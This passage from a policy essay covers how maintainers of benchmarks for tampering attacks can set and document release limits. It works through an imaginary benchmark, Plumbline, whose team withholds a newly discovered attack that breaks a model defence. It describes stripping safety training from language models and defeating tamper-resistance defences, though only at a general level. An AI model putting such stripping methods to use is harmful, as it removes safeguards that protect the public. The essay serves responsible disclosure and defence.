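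To assess novelty, the maintainer should compare each attack with named public tools as of a stated date. The entry should explain what the benchmark makes easier and for whom. Saying that the method is already known isn't enough, since that was also true of Heretic. The entry should also keep the first release date as a second point of comparison, so that small additions don't build up unnoticed.

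The entry on notice can list in a few lines who received the attack and when, what they replied, and when the team will publish. If nobody needed notice, the maintainer should explain why.

If the team restricts access to anything, applicants need to know what evidence to provide, who decides, how long it takes and what they may pass on. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, asks for an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. In a closer precedent, Microsoft researchers studied whether AI-designed sequences could get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. They decided that some of their tools could help people evade those checks, so they set up tiered access with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest logging each user's access and hiding identifying marks in each copy. Logs are easy to keep, but marks are less promising for attack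 code because anyone can rewrite it.

A benchmark that accepts outside attacks needs a rule for them before the first one arrives. Anyone can see a pull request (a proposal to add code) to a public GitHub repository as soon as the contributor opens it, before any maintainer has read it. Contributors therefore need a private address for sending two kinds of attack: those that beat a defence no public attack has beaten, and those that work on a model with no public stripped copy. The rule should acknowledge that the maintainer can't stop contributors from publishing these attacks elsewhere.

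The responsible contact should be a named person who can take files down, and there should be a deputy. Students graduate and grants end, so someone with a serious report may otherwise wait weeks for a reply from an abandoned inbox. NIST asks developers for clear reporting channels and responsibility for incidents, and this is one of the easier parts of its guide for a small team to copy.

The last entry lists events that force a review. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends linking thresholds, set in advance, to particular measures, such as tiered access. Similarly, a benchmark team could halt new releases after a leak, a credible report of misuse, the addition of a more capable model or the first break of a defence, and resume them only after rereading the whole document. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months, would catch changes that nobody had noticed. NIST also suggests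 comparing past risk predictions with what happened, which would give the team a definite task at each review.

Some events should loosen the limits. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that restricting virus data could slow the response to an outbreak, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that causes a major one. Similarly, once another team has published an equivalent attack, withholding the benchmark's version mostly inconveniences researchers.

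### A sample entry

Suppose a university team is about to release Plumbline, an imaginary benchmark with four known attacks for small language models.

| Entry | Plumbline, 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Limit | Nothing here will be the first public means of stripping a model or beating a defence |
| Supported models | Six named models of up to 8 billion parameters. Once stripped, the best gets 72% on WMDP's biology questions. Practical help to a novice: untested |
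| Excluded domains and data | Image models, child abuse material, expert-checked hazardous answers, data from Biosecurity Data Level 1 upwards |
| Released | Attack code, tuned settings, scoring, overall results |
| Withheld | Stripped weights and model answers. 200 harmful training examples are available on request |
| Novelty | Public tools already run all four attacks, and stripped copies of all six models are online. Plumbline puts the attacks behind one command |
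| Notified | Inventors of the two defences tested, on 15 January. One corrected a setting |
| Access terms | For the training examples: published work or a referee, no redistribution, a decision within 14 days |
| Contributed attacks | First breaks go to a private address. Everything else can be a public pull request |
| Contact | The project lead and a deputy, both named. Either can remove files |
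| Review | Every six months, and after a new model, first break, leak, misuse report or 5,000 downloads in a year |

The team releases its tuned settings because TamperBench's public search could find similar ones in a few hours, and because other researchers need them to repeat the results. Its reason for restricting access to the training examples is weaker, since attackers can easily make their own. The restriction therefore mostly keeps unpleasant text from being casually shared.

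The download trigger is there because Plumbline, like Heretic, makes known attacks more convenient. The threshold of five thousand downloads is arbitrary, but the team commits to reassess Plumbline if it becomes much more popular than a research tool should be.

### When a contributor breaks a defence

In May 2027 a contributor emails Plumbline an attack on Keel, an imaginary defence that had withstood every public attack. A developer has released a 7-billion-parameter model only with Keel's protection, and nobody has published a copy with that protection stripped. With the new attack, the chance of stripping it rises from 5% to 80%. The developer also plans to protect a far larger model with Keel in July.

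Publishing the attack would break Plumbline's limit, so the team revises the document before doing anything else.

| Entry | Revised on 6 May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Supported models | Adds the Keel-protected model. Notes that a far more capable model may have the same defence in July |
| Released | The finding that Keel fails, with scores and the general type of attack |
| Withheld | The new attack's code, settings and detailed method |
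| Novelty | First known break of Keel. No public stripped copy of the model |
| Notified | The developer and Keel's inventor, on 6 May, with full code |
| Access terms | Nobody else receives the code. Researchers can submit a defended model and get scores back |
| Review | When the developer decides about July, when an equivalent attack is public, or on 1 August |

The other entries do not change. The team withholds the detailed method as well as the code because a coding agent could probably rebuild the code from the method.

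The team considered giving the code to 20 vetted researchers. On the earlier guesses, full release would add 7.5 hostile successes a year. If 1% of the 20 were hostile, their own misuse would add only 20 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.15. But if there were also a 10% chance that a copy leaked and had the same effect as full release, that would add 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75, five times as much. Vetting does little to prevent a leak from an honest researcher's badly secured laptop, so the team decided to run the attack itself instead of sharing the code.

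For Plumbline, a researcher uploads a defended model, the team runs the attack, and only the scores go back. This arrangement comes from health research, where scientists using a "trusted research environment" send their code to the data and receive only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same for the most sensitive biological data, with a ban on exporting the weights of models trained on it. The drawbacks for Plumbline are that outsiders can't inspect the attack for mistakes and the team has to pay for the computing.

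If the developer drops Keel from the July model, the remaining danger is limited to one small model, and the team can decide openly whether to relax its limit. If the developer uses Keel anyway, the case for withholding the code gets stronger, because the attack may work on a much more capable model. In both cases the finding that Keel fails should stay public, since other developers may be thinking of using it.

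### Objections to a written ceiling

A list of supported models doesn't stop anyone from loading a different one, because attack code is usually general and a user can delete a built-in check in a minute. A maintainer can still make stronger models harder to attack by not publishing tuned settings for them, or by not writing the extra software that very large models need. The Safety Gap Toolkit's size limit was an obstacle of this kind, though a capable programmer or coding agent could probably get past it.

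Anyone can also copy a public repository, delete the harm ceiling and add whatever the maintainer refused to include. But they can copy only what the maintainer has published. Plumbline's team applied its limit in May by keeping the Keel attack off the site, so no copy can include the team's version.

The objection about gates is more serious, because an independent researcher may have no institutional email address and no well-known referee. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two main principles and want criteria that work for legitimate users in unusual circumstances, which is hard to achieve. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also recommends access for verified scientists, but notes that nobody has systematically deployed a way to verify them for AI biosecurity.

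Some tracking is still reasonable for hazardous material. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data-level proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but not through anonymous downloads "where no one can track who downloads it". Most tampering artifacts are far less dangerous than the worst pathogen data, so it is best to gate very little. Where a gate is necessary, the maintainer can accept several kinds of evidence, promise a quick answer, let someone outside the team hear appeals, and publish the number of refusals. It also helps if the maintainer runs attacks for other people. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for users who reach a tool through a hosted service, since those users never hold the tool.

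A written ceiling may also give people false reassurance. The maintainer wants to publish, yet both sets the limit and judges whether the release meets it. A neat table can make guesses look like measurements, and there is no evidence yet that ceilings reduce misuse. The maintainer can't fully answer this objection, but can reduce the problem by labeling each guess, asking someone with no stake in the paper to read the document, and publishing any disagreement. If a ceiling has never delayed or changed a release after several reviews, readers should suspect that it is too high.

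### Which limits bind

Withholding an artifact is the firmest limit a maintainer can set. Even people who disagree with the Plumbline team's reasoning can't download its copy of the Keel attack, although they may write their own. The entries on withheld artifacts and contributed attacks therefore deserve most of the effort.

Legal limits apply whether or not the maintainer writes them down. British law on abuse images already applies, and the offence covering generators of such images will apply once ministers bring it into force. A hosting site that knowingly keeps such a generator would then risk prosecution too, even if it generally allows dual-use code. Access agreements bind the people who sign them, but a maintainer may never learn of a breach and may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

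The supported-model list, the novelty comparison and the exclusions in a README mainly inform readers, and they don't restrain a stranger who already has the code. NIST's draft, the laboratories' thresholds and the biosecurity proposals don't bind a benchmark maintainer either. A maintainer who publicly adopts them is weakly bound, because readers can then point to a release that breaks the team's own limit. Readers can only do this if the ceiling is public, dated and specific, and its old versions are still available.
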